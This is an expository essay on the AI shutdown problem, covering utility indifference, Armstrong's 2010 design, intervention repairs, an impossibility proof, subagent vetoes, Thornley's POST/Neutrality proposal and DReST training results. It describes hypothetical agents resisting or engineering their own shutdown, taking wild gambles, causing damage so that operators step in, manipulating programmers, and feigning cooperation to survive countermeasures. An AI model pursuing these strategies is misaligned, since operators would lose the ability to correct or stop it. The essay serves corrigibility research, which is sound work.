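Suppose an agent expects utility 10 if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that its operators will press its shutdown button. The agent can block the button or press it itself, and either action reduces its utility by 1. If shutdown is worth 4 to the agent, leaving the button alone is worth 7 and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. If shutdown is worth 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13 and pressing it is worth 15, so the agent presses it. The agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 8 and 12, and this range narrows towards 10 as the utility lost by interfering shrinks.

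No fixed value for shutdown stays in the right range for long. An agent that values shutdown at 10 will resist it if a prize raises the agent's prospects to 100, and will seek it if those prospects fall to 2. Soares and colleagues therefore let the value of shutdown change with the agent's prospects. Their method is a variation on one that their co-author Stuart Armstrong presented in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which he had adapted from an idea he published in 2010. Such designs are called utility indifference because they adjust the agent's utilities so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown.

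### The correction term

In the model in *Corrigibility*, the agent acts, makes an observation that includes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. The designers supply two utility functions. The ordinary utility, u, is their first attempt at describing the agent's job, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, s, rewards the agent for shutting down properly.

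If the button stays unpressed, the agent receives u. If someone presses it, the agent receives s plus a correction term c. For any first action, let ū be the average ordinary utility over the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and let s̄ be the average shutdown utility over the outcomes in which someone presses it. The correction term is

c = ū − s̄.

Adding ū compensates the agent for what it would have gained if nobody had pressed the button. Subtracting s̄ removes what it expects to gain from shutting down. If ū is 10 and s̄ is 3, the correction is 7, which raises the value of shutdown from 3 to 10.

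The term c is the same for every action available at the last step, so it can't affect which one the agent chooses. An agent that sees the button pressed takes the action with the highest s, which is to shut down. The definition is therefore not circular, even though s̄ depends on what the agent does after the press and the agent chooses that action using a utility that contains c.

Let p be the probability of a press, given the first action. The agent values that action at

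V = (1 − p)ū + p(s̄ + c) = (1 − p)ū + p(s̄ + ū − s̄) = ū.

The agent's value no longer depends on the probability that the button is pressed. Blocking the button or pressing it would now lower that value from 10 to 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not give up any value, however little, merely to change the probability of a press.

But ū is an average over only some of the outcomes. Written out, it is

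ū = (Σ wᵢuᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ), with both sums over the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed.

This is the survival-conditioned formula, with shutdown in place of destruction. The agent's expected utility still includes every outcome at full weight, but the designers make shutdown exactly as good as the average of the other outcomes, recalculated for each action. Because the correction term changes with the action, it can reproduce the survival-conditioned agent's choices, which no fixed utility for destruction could do.

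Suppose that losing the standard lottery triggers the agent's off button and that s is 0. The button stays unpressed only after a win, so ū is 100 and the correction is also 100. The agent values the gamble at 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 and prefers it to declining, which is worth 10. *Human Control* (2023) formulates utility indifference this way, as maximizing expected reward given that no shutdown request arrives. It adds that such an agent does not prepare for the possibility of a request.

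### A coin and a small arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. The agent's ordinary utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses the off button if the coin lands tails.

Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average over cases where it stays unpressed is (0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 10. The agent builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units of utility to do so. The coin is still fair, so the arm switches the agent off half the time.

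The agent has to build the arm before the toss. Once it knows that the coin has landed tails, its ordinary utility is 0 whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing from a press. The arm is a precommitment, like the device that destroys a losing agent in the standard lottery. Even if the arm failed one time in ten, the average over cases where the button stays unpressed would be 5 / 0.55, or about 9.1.

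The agent also has reason to prevent shutdowns that would follow good news. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the average would include only tails, with utility 0. The agent would give up as much as 5 units of utility to remove that arm. Soares and colleagues give a more worrying version, in which the agent realizes that its programmers would try to shut it down if it received something it considered very good. It would then have an incentive to modify the programmers to remove this tendency.

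### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues describe the agent as managing the news, which means acting to get evidence of a good outcome without making that outcome more likely. Once the arm is in place, an unpressed button proves that the coin landed heads. The agent averages only over the cases where the button stays unpressed, so it values the arm as if the arm controlled the coin.

The phrase comes from David Lewis, who in 1981 criticized evidential decision theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues find their agent's behavior reminiscent of that theory, but the resemblance is only partial. A standard evidential agent conditions only on its own action, and building an arm is not evidence about how a fair coin will land. The indifferent agent also conditions on the button staying unpressed, and building the arm changes what an unpressed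 button implies about the coin.

We can also describe the agent as acting as if it were certain that nothing would press the button. If an agent actually believed this, and also knew that an arm would press the button on tails, it would have to conclude that the coin could not land tails. Like the survival-conditioned agent, the indifferent agent can act this way without holding either belief.

### Wild gambles, and harm done to get switched off

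The agent would build such an arm no matter how unlikely its favorite outcome was. Soares and colleagues predict that the agent would take wild gambles and cause its own shutdown "in all but the best of outcomes".

A shutdown is less final than destruction, since the operators can repair the agent and restart it, but they can't undo the gamble. Suppose an agent manages a company's savings of 10 million, and its ordinary utility is the amount it ends up with, in millions. It could bet everything on a 1 percent chance of 100 million and set up a mechanism that presses the agent's shutdown button if the bet loses. The agent would value this plan at 100 and leaving the money alone at 10, so it would bet. In 99 cases out of 100, the company would lose its savings and the agent would be shut down, even though the button worked as designed.

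An agent that can't reach its own button could get people to press it instead. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent may precommit to destructive actions whenever something goes less well than it could have, because the programmers would then shut the agent down. In the coin example, the agent could replace the arm with a program that causes damage if the coin lands tails.

Suppose the damage lowers the agent's ordinary utility to −50, and r is the probability that the operators fail to shut it down afterwards. The plan is worth

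(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × r × (−50)) / (0.5 + 0.5r).

If the operators fail 1 percent of the time, the plan is worth about 9.4 to the agent, which therefore prefers it to watching the coin, worth 5. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the plan is worth about 7.1, and above about 9 percent the agent would rather watch the coin. So the more reliably the operators switch off a misbehaving machine, the more attractive the plan is to the agent. Here too, the agent would have to commit to the program in advance, because after tails it would prefer 0 to −50.

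Harsher penalties would not always help. If the operators never failed, a damage penalty in the ordinary utility would apply only in outcomes that the agent leaves out of its average. Adding the penalty to the shutdown utility would not work either, because it would lower s̄ and raise the correction term by the same amount.

### The 2010 lottery exchange

An online commenter had raised the same worry five years earlier, about Armstrong's original proposal. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose makers don't fully understand its motives, and an observer ready to detonate explosives if it turns against them. A sufficiently clever AI would first take control of the explosives or the observer. But if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, taking control of them would be an extra step that could go wrong. In Armstrong's online post about the same idea, *AI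 indifference through utility manipulation*, an AI that tries to seize power has a 1 percent chance of failing if it ignores the observer and a 2 percent chance if it also tries to control the observer, so an AI that is indifferent to the explosion would leave the observer alone.

The commenter proposed a lottery with a 1 percent chance of winning 99 and a 99 percent chance of losing 1. An ordinary agent would value it at 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, the same as not playing. An agent indifferent to its own destruction could enter and commit to being destroyed if it lost. It would then survive only if it won, so its average over the outcomes it survived would be 99, and indifference would make it value the outcomes where it was destroyed at 99 too. The commenter recognized that the agent would have no reason to go through with its destruction after a loss, so the plan included a commitment.

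One reply in the thread was that indifference only makes being destroyed as good as surviving in the same situation. An agent that lost the gamble and was destroyed would be as well off as one that lost and survived, so destruction could not turn a loss into a win.

The commenter then devised a case in which the two situations seemed to merge. In the post, Armstrong had grouped together all worlds that the agent could not tell apart by any observation before the event it was indifferent to. Suppose this event is the agent learning, at midnight, whether anyone has tried to destroy it that day, and that any attempt succeeds at that point. The agent builds a helper that enters a lottery drawn at 11 p.m. If the helper loses, it tries to destroy the agent. If it wins, it sends the agent the winnings at 1 a.m.

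The agent observes nothing until midnight, so all the wins and losses belong to one group. In that group, the agent has won in nearly every world without an attack. The correction therefore makes the worlds with an attack as good as winning.

Armstrong answered that his report defined the event more narrowly, as the result of one particular quantum measurement inside the detonator, and that the AI is indifferent only to that result. A helper could trigger the detonator after a loss, but the lottery would already be lost whichever result the measurement gave. He thought the AI's indifference could fail only if someone could change the probabilities of quantum events, or specifically offered the AI a reward for giving up its indifference. The commenter accepted the answer and said the definition based on observations had caused part of the confusion.

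### Why a lost lottery stays lost

In Armstrong's report, X is a random event with two possible results. X = 1 has probability p and sets off the explosives, while X = 0 leaves the AI unharmed. Armstrong sorts the worlds in which X occurs into groups that have the same history up to X. He then splits each group E into the worlds E₁, where X = 1, and the worlds E₀, where X = 0. If U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two parts, the AI's new utility v is

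- v = u, if X = 0 or X never occurs;
- v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀), if X = 1.

This correction has the same form as the one in *Corrigibility*. It subtracts the average utility the AI would get in worlds where the explosives go off and adds the average it would get in worlds where they don't. But Armstrong calculates both averages within a single group, so he never compares a world where the AI lost a lottery with one where it won.

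Armstrong's first idea was to use one correction for all worlds, but Nick Bostrom pointed out that further information could then destroy the AI's indifference. Armstrong illustrated this in the thread with an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. Its utility is 2 in every case except an explosion without a backup, which is worth 0. If all four cases are equally likely, the explosion worlds average 1 and the others average 2, so a single correction adds 1 to every explosion world. An explosion is then worth 3 with a backup and 1 without, which averages to 2, the same as no explosion. But if the AI learns that it has no backup, it compares 1 with 2 and wants to prevent the explosion. If each history has its own correction, an explosion is worth 2 with or without a backup.

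Suppose that losing the standard lottery triggers the detonator. X then occurs only in worlds where the AI has lost. If the AI loses and X = 0, it survives with utility 9, so the correction makes an explosion worth 9 as well. The AI values the plan at 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91, the same as playing without explosives, and declines.

Another commenter suggested getting the same result by changing the AI's probabilities. The designers would set the probability of every world with X = 1 to zero and scale up the probabilities of worlds with X = 0 so that the total is still one. The survival-conditioned agent also rescales weights, but if it survives only by winning, all the missing weight goes to worlds where it wins. Under the commenter's proposal, the weight of worlds where the AI loses and is blown up goes to worlds where it loses and survives, so losing still has 99 percent of the total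 weight.

Armstrong agreed that changing the probabilities would have the same effect, but he preferred to change the utilities. An AI with altered probabilities would believe an event was impossible and might then see it happen. It would also still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might try to correct its own beliefs.

The repair depends on the AI having no influence over X. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant. The measurement must leave some chance that X = 0, because without surviving losers to average over, the correction would divide by zero. That chance can be very small. If the explosives fail once in a million times, losers who survive the detonator make up about a millionth of all outcomes, and their utility of 9 sets the value of every other losing world.

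Armstrong also proves that the AI can begin with coarse groups and refine them later. Because X has the same probability whatever happened before, the worlds with X = 0 contain the same mix of histories as the worlds with X = 1. Even if the AI grouped winning and losing worlds together, 99 percent of the worlds with X = 0 would still be losing ones. In the commenter's midnight case, by contrast, the agent survives only if it wins.

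### What the 2015 version lost

The agent in *Corrigibility* is indifferent to the press itself, but its first action can be to build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The correction term depends only on that first action, so when the arm presses the button, the agent receives the average value of the outcomes that could have followed from building the arm without a press. The coin lands heads in all of those outcomes.

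Armstrong's method would require a random measurement between the button and the shutdown. The arm would press the button on tails, and the measurement would then switch the agent off with a probability just below 1. The correction would compare an agent shut down after tails with one that kept running after tails, whose utility is 0. The arm would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no more than watching, so the agent would not give up any utility to build it.

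| Plan | 2015 correction | 2010 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the standard lottery | 10 | 10 |
| Play, with shutdown on losing | 100 | 9.91 |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 |

The model in *Corrigibility* can't represent this comparison, because the agent observes the coin and the press at the same time. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many steps would need a separate correction for every partial history of actions and observations. This would help if the agent saw the coin before the arm moved, since the correction after tails would then be based on tails alone. But the agent could wait to look at the coin until after the arm had acted. Its history would then be the same after heads as after tails, and the arm would be worth 10 again. The commenter's agent did the same by observing nothing until midnight.

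Armstrong's correction stops the AI from improving its odds this way, but the AI still behaves as if the explosives could never go off, so it could still make other bad bets. The explosives may also provide little protection. The commenter who suggested changing the probabilities objected that the observer might have other ways to stop the AI, such as cutting the power, so the AI would avoid alarming the observer and seem cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might then make little difference, though he thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, giving people some time.

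## Can an agent be indifferent to shutdown without taking bad bets?

Armstrong's 2010 design put a random measurement between the trigger and the explosives, so the agent could not discount a lottery loss by pulling the trigger. Later designers achieved the same result more directly by having the agent plan as if nothing could press its shutdown button. Such an agent has no reason to arrange its own shutdown, but it misjudges every bet that depends on whether a shutdown happens. A short proof shows that any agent indifferent to shutdown has some problem of this kind.

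### Intervening on the button

The agent in *Corrigibility* averages only over the worlds where the button stays unpressed, so it gains by making bad worlds end in a press. The repair is to intervene on the button instead. The agent keeps every world at its original weight and asks how each one would turn out if something held the button up. If uᵢ* is the utility of outcome i with the button held up, an action is worth

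V = Σ wᵢuᵢ*, over all outcomes.

Suppose again that losing the standard lottery triggers the off button. Winning still brings 100. In the losing worlds, the agent imagines that the button isn't pressed and it carries on with 9. The plan is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91, the same as plain play, so the agent declines. The small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 5, no more than watching the coin. The program that does damage on tails so that the operators will step in is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, because the agent now expects to live with the damage.

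The repair also works when a helper acts while the agent can't observe anything. In an example from online discussion, an AI builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper receives from 1 to 10 units of material, each amount equally likely, and makes one paperclip from each unit. If the helper presses the AI's button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, the average over the unpressed cases is 8 paperclips. An AI that intervenes on the button averages over all ten cases and gets 5.5, regardless of when the helper presses it.

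The agent still has to obey when someone actually presses the button, so the intervention affects only the plans it makes before then. After a press, the agent switches to its shutdown utility.

Designers also have to decide where to intervene. Armstrong's random measurement comes after the button is pressed, so his agent expects people to press it and find that nothing happens. The agent would prepare for how they might react, such as by panicking, pressing it again or cutting the power. An agent that plans as if nobody ever manages to press the button prepares for calmer operators, but it has to imagine that they always fail when they try.

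Either way, the repair covers only the mechanism the designers specify. To repair a survival-conditioned agent, they would have to intervene on everything that could destroy it.

### Bets at any odds

The repaired agent still plans as if it will never be shut down. It will therefore bet against its own shutdown at any odds, as one participant in the discussion of Armstrong's later designs pointed out.

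Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible a year from now. Someone offers it a bet that creates one paperclip if the button stays unpressed and destroys a million if anyone presses it. A researcher seals the bet in a container and opens it after 364 days, so the bet can't influence whether anyone presses the button. If the chance of a press is 50 percent, the bet loses about 500,000 paperclips on average. The agent values the bet at a gain of one paperclip and accepts it. It would accept even if the chance of a press were 99 percent.

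The agent in *Corrigibility* also takes this bet, as does a survival-conditioned agent if pressing the button destroys it. Intervening removes the reward for causing a shutdown, but the agent still ignores the losses its choices cause in the worlds where a shutdown happens. For the same reason, it sees no point in keeping the button working. In another online example, a robot has to fill a cauldron, and a broken circuit breaker has disabled its stop button. The robot is certain that nobody will press the button, so it considers repairing the breaker a waste of time.

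The designer can reduce this problem by having the agent plan for both cases, as if a fixed chance q decided whether the button was pressed. With q at 50 percent, the robot would accept a small loss to repair the breaker, because it wants to know whether to stop. It would still neither seek out the button nor protect it, because it believes it can't change the odds, and it might step on the button if someone left it on the floor.

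This agent no longer accepts every bet against shutdown, but it bets at the designer's odds instead of the true ones. Suppose the designer's odds are 50 percent, the real chance that someone presses the button is 1 percent, and a bet pays 3 if someone does and costs 2 if nobody does. If both of the agent's goals count the money, it values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and accepts, although the true average is a loss of 1.95. The design's inventor later marked it as obsolete because it would get such side bets wrong.

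### Two countries at war

A proof published online shows why these repairs keep leading agents to take bad bets. It concerns two conditions that a designer might want an indifferent agent to meet. Let P be the event the agent should be indifferent to, such as its own shutdown.

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make P equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action is better than another given that P happens, and also better given that P doesn't happen, the agent prefers it.

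The second condition expresses the idea that the agent should not give up anything merely to change the probability of P. An agent that broke it would turn down an option that was better whether or not P held, because of the other option's effect on the probability of P.

The proof replaces shutdown with a war between Northland and Southland that exactly one of them will win. The agent may profit from the war but should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A correct bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He also argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits will probably surrender, which lowers its chance of winning to 10 percent.

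| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: to Northland, bet on Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS: to Northland, bet on Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS: to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN: to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, so the agent must prefer NS, which has the higher expected utility. But SS avoids the courier's fee, which makes it better than NS whoever wins. Weak indifference therefore makes the agent prefer SS to NS. SS and SN also give Northland the same chance of winning, so the agent must prefer SN. But NN is better than SN whoever wins, so the agent prefers NN to SN, and its preferences form a cycle.

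An agent can avoid circular preferences only by violating one of the conditions in at least one case. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer violates weak indifference. It accepts either NS or SN, and pays the courier's fee because his visit makes its bet likely to win. An agent that plans as if Northland were certain to win takes its values from the third column and ranks the actions NN, SN, SS, NS. This ranking is not circular and respects weak indifference, but it puts NN above NS, so the agent backs a country that will probably lose. An agent that plans with fixed even odds values NN and SS at 0.5 each and the other two at 0.4, so it also chooses an action that is really worth 0.1.

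### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies to any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes, because someone could always construct a similar set of four actions. It doesn't show that an agent will meet such a set in practice, or that the agent's bad choices will be serious. Its author recommends looking for designs that break one of the conditions in clear, limited ways.

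One commenter suggested tossing a fair coin between NS and SN. This keeps the expected utility at 0.8 and gives each country an even chance. The agent would then get 0.8 on average whichever country won, so neither condition favors any of the four original actions over the toss. But the preferences become circular again if someone offers the actions two at a time, and the coin toss works only if NS and SN are exactly tied.

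Other commenters doubted that a designer should want both conditions. Suppose an AI has to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes everyone love the AI too much to switch it off. Either plan leaves almost no chance that anyone presses the shutdown button, so under sane pure bets the AI must choose the plan with more utility, which is the virus. The condition compares only the probability of a press, which can be the same whether people are content or the AI has rewritten their wishes.

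Another commenter wanted the AI to care only about what happens while its switch is on, without planning for good outcomes for itself after a shutdown. The proof's author replied that such an AI would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. The commenter accepted this, which is reasonable if the agent controls little that others could lose, but the design would be a poor one for an agent that manages a company's savings.

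Some people rejected indifference altogether and argued that an AI should want to shut down when its users want it to. Another commenter pointed out that such an AI has an interest in what its users want. It could serve that interest by being helpful, but also by deceiving them about how helpful it is.

### Two subagents with a veto

One proposal from online discussion starts from the premise that a single planner will have false odds about whether the shutdown button will be pressed, and splits the agent into two subagents. A working subagent pursues the ordinary utility and plans as if it were certain that no one will press the button. A shutdown subagent pursues the shutdown utility and plans as if someone certainly will. Either can veto any action, and after a veto the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

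The two subagents begin by betting all their influence on the button. The working subagent is certain that nobody will press it, so it agrees to hand over control if someone does. The shutdown subagent agrees to give up control if there is no press, because it is certain there will be one. Once the button's state is known, whichever subagent was right controls the agent, so the agent works until a press and shuts down after one. Before the state is known, the agent takes only actions that both subagents consider at least as good as the default. It therefore won't build a helper that ignores the button if the shutdown subagent expects that helper to cause trouble after a press.

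Both subagents have to intervene on the button, because conditioning on it would again give them a reason to manipulate it. A commenter imagined three equally likely cases: someone presses the button, nobody presses it, or the AI gets control of it. The first two are worth 0 to both subagents, and the third is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If they agree to press the button in the third case, the working subagent averages 0 over the unpressed cases and the shutdown subagent averages −3 over the pressed ones. If they agree not to press it, those averages rise to 3 and 0, so both prefer to manipulate the button. When they intervene instead, each averages over all three cases and gets 2 or −2 whatever they agree to do, so manipulation gains them nothing. The commenter conceded that his example had assumed conditioning.

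The betting objection is harder to answer. Each subagent treats the button's state as independent of everything that would normally cause a press, including the operator's attempt to press it. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator tries to press the button, and a trader sells a ticket that pays 10 if the operator's attempt and the button's state disagree. The working subagent expects the button to stay up even if the operator tries to press it, so it values the ticket at 5. The shutdown subagent expects the button to go down even if the operator leaves it alone, so it also values the ticket at 5. If both subagents care about money, they will agree to pay 4 for the ticket. In reality, the button goes down when the operator presses it, so the ticket almost never pays.

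One of the proposal's defenders suggested adding a third subagent that keeps the true model of the world and cares only about winning bets against the other two. Its trades would correct the agent's odds. He had no argument yet that the third subagent would leave the button alone, and the proof about the two countries gives some reason to doubt it. If the corrections stopped the agent from taking any bad bets, the agent would have to give up weak indifference in at least some cases.

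The design has other gaps. If doing nothing is the default, a subagent that wants only to shut down may veto all work. Each subagent would gain from disabling the other and its veto. The agent also would not protect its operators, since both subagents plan as if the button can be pressed without a living operator.

### No preference between lives of different length

The designs so far give the agent a complete set of preferences and then adjust them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does before its shutdown. The agent therefore has no preference between a trajectory that ends in a shutdown today and one that ends in a shutdown next year.

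Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, adding one coin to the long life makes it choose the long one. An agent with no preference between them may still have none after the coin is added. Thornley defines preferences by behavior, so an agent without a preference chooses at random. When it can choose with certainty how long it lives, it picks a length at random and then does the best it can within that length.

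An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be alarming. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run before shutdown. The chance of an early shutdown might be 1 percent if it resists and 99 percent if it doesn't, but a short run and a long run are both possible either way. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never learn that it was wrong, whatever it saw, and would accept any odds to bet against that length. Thornley therefore extends the agent's preferences to lotteries. It can prefer one lottery to another if both make the same lengths possible, even with very different probabilities.

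The next step is a principle Thornley calls Neutrality, under which an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. More precisely, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses it. Similarly, if a shop gives away ice cream and a wheel decides the flavor, a customer with no preference between the flavors won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

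In his example, an agent wants only paperclips.

| Option | Chance of the short life | Paperclips in the short life | Paperclips in the long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resisting uses up one paperclip but makes the long life much more likely, so an ordinary maximizer resists. The neutral agent only compares lives of the same length. Allowing the shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short life and 3 instead of 2 in the long life, so it allows the shutdown.

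This looks like a well-known mistake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying keeps him out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver can pay a shady character to protect a parked car. He replies that the case depends on the driver preferring to pay and keep an intact windshield over saving the money and finding it smashed. The neutral agent has no such preference between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with two. This reply shows that the agent isn't inconsistent, but it doesn't help the people who wanted the extra paperclips.

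Neutrality says nothing when one option is better in short lives and another in long lives. For those cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from POST and some further assumptions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as a rule: choose X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), with both sums over the possible lengths l.

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's life has length l. The probability of each length doesn't appear. Cullen and colleagues explain that the agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it cannot affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. The scale of u for each length can make some lengths more important than others, but the agent's actions can't change that importance.

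Neutrality is the weak indifference condition with the length of the agent's life in place of the war, so by the proof this agent must sometimes bet badly. It still refuses a bet that gains one paperclip in a long life and loses a million in a short one, because the sum is large and negative. Its errors resemble those of the robot with a fixed q. If it gives both lengths equal importance and the real probability of a long life is 1 percent, it will accept a bet that gains three paperclips in the long life and loses two in the short one.

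### Sorting outcomes by length

Since u(X | l) is a conditional average, a neutral agent might gain by changing which outcomes fall under which condition, as the agent in *Corrigibility* does. The calculations below are inferred from the Neutrality+ formula.

Suppose the agent will run for either a day or a year, and gives the two lengths equal importance. The standard lottery happens on the first morning, and its prizes are worth the same however long the agent runs. The agent can also set up a mechanism that makes it run for a day if it loses and a year if it wins.

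| Plan | Short life | Long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Play, length unrelated to the result | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 |
| Play, short life after a loss, long life after a win | 9 | 100 | 54.5 |

With the mechanism, the agent plays even though its chance of winning is still 1 percent. It values playing at 54.5, the same as the branch-counting agent does, because it treats the two lengths of life like two equal branches. It would still play if it gave the long life less importance, as long as that importance was above 1/91.

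The plan can also work with a mechanism much less reliable than a self-destruction device. Losers who live long lower the long-life average, but only towards 9. If 10 percent of losers live long, that average is about 17.3 and the plan is worth about 13.2. The plan is better than declining until about 45 percent of losers live long.

The problem gets worse with more possible lengths. With 100 equally important lengths, the agent could put every loss into one and spread its wins over the other 99. The plan would be worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 9 = 99.09, nearly as much as the survival-conditioned agent's 100. The agent would need very fine control over its shutdown date to do this.

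Thornley's result about allowing shutdown does not rule out the mechanism. The result applies when the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good given every length of life, but here declining the mechanism is worse given a long life. The agent would give up nothing just to live longer, but it would give something up to link the length of its life to its luck. It would have to set up this link before the draw, because after a loss both lengths are worth 9 and it has no reason to give up anything for either.

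In an online discussion of related plans, a defender of the proposal argued that neutral agents won't give anything up to hide what they are doing, since hiding only makes an early shutdown less likely. People could then notice the plan and step in. The argument holds if the operators respond by shutting the agent down, because that only makes a short life more likely. If they cancelled the lottery and left the agent running, it would lose the prize in its long life, so it would have some reason to keep the plan secret.

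The gain would disappear if the agent intervened on the length of its life. It would calculate how the lottery would turn out if its life were long regardless of the draw, then do the same for a short life, and get 9.91 both times.

### Training agents to choose at random

Unlike most rival proposals, Thornley's comes with a training method that researchers have tried. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) used a reward function called DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories") in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

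The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. In one layout that Cullen and colleagues describe, shutdown comes after two steps, and a button delays it by one. Without the button, the best the agent can reach is a coin worth 2. With it, the agent can reach a coin worth 4. It plays the same grid many times in a row and can't remember its earlier choices. In round i, a coin of value c earns

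r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length.

Dividing by m makes a coin worth 2 in a short life count as much as a coin worth 4 in a long one. The other factor reduces the reward for repeating a length. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first choice in the second round multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. After ten identical choices, the multipliers are about 0.59 for repeating and 1.69 for switching. The agent doesn't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately take turns and does best by choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that the best policies under this reward choose each length equally often and collect as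 much as possible within it.

The researchers score usefulness as the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They score neutrality as the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. Thornley and colleagues found that their simple agents learned to be useful and neutral. But Cullen and colleagues note that those agents used a basic learning algorithm and trained on a single grid.

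Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with designs the networks had not seen. They also trained a language model on written versions of the task with five possible answers.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
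| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

For comparison, an agent that chose one length 79 percent of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.74. The PPO networks were 11 percent more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, and the A2C networks were 18 percent more useful. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the networks from memorizing the training grids.

Usefulness in this sense doesn't count what an agent loses by being neutral. In the layout with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the delay button collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one collects an average of 3. If the far coin were worth 100, they would collect 100 and 51. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this loss has no upper limit, and doubts that designers have shown the danger to be great enough to justify it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would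 be a better measure of usefulness in the everyday sense. They avoid it because an agent that maximized it would always choose the longer life, and so might resist shutdown.

An online post about the same line of work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a test closer to the original worry, in which language models could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Training with DReST cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59 percent to 1 percent for Qwen and from 53 percent to roughly zero for Llama. The change is large for models that had not trained on such choices, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never give anything up merely to change when it is shut down. To test the sorting strategy directly,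 researchers could offer the models a lottery and let them tie the date of their shutdown to its result.

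## Could training produce an agent that ignores its own destruction?

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce a survival-conditioned agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over a run. Destruction ends the run, so the agent gets zero in place of every reward it would have earned afterwards, and it counts those zeros at their full probability.

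Whether such an agent avoids destruction depends on the sign of its rewards. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step. Destruction after step 30 leaves it with a total of 30 instead of 100, so it learns to avoid destruction. If the designers instead give it a reward of −1 at each step to make it hurry, destruction after step 30 leaves it with −30 instead of −100, so it learns to seek destruction. The two agents differ only in that the designers subtracted 2 from every reward except the zeros that follow destruction.

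Most reinforcement learning also discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial by Sergey Levine, explains that this is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, of permanently entering a state that gives no reward. With γ at 0.99, an agent learns as if it had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed at each step, regardless of the real danger.

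### AIXI and its missing probability

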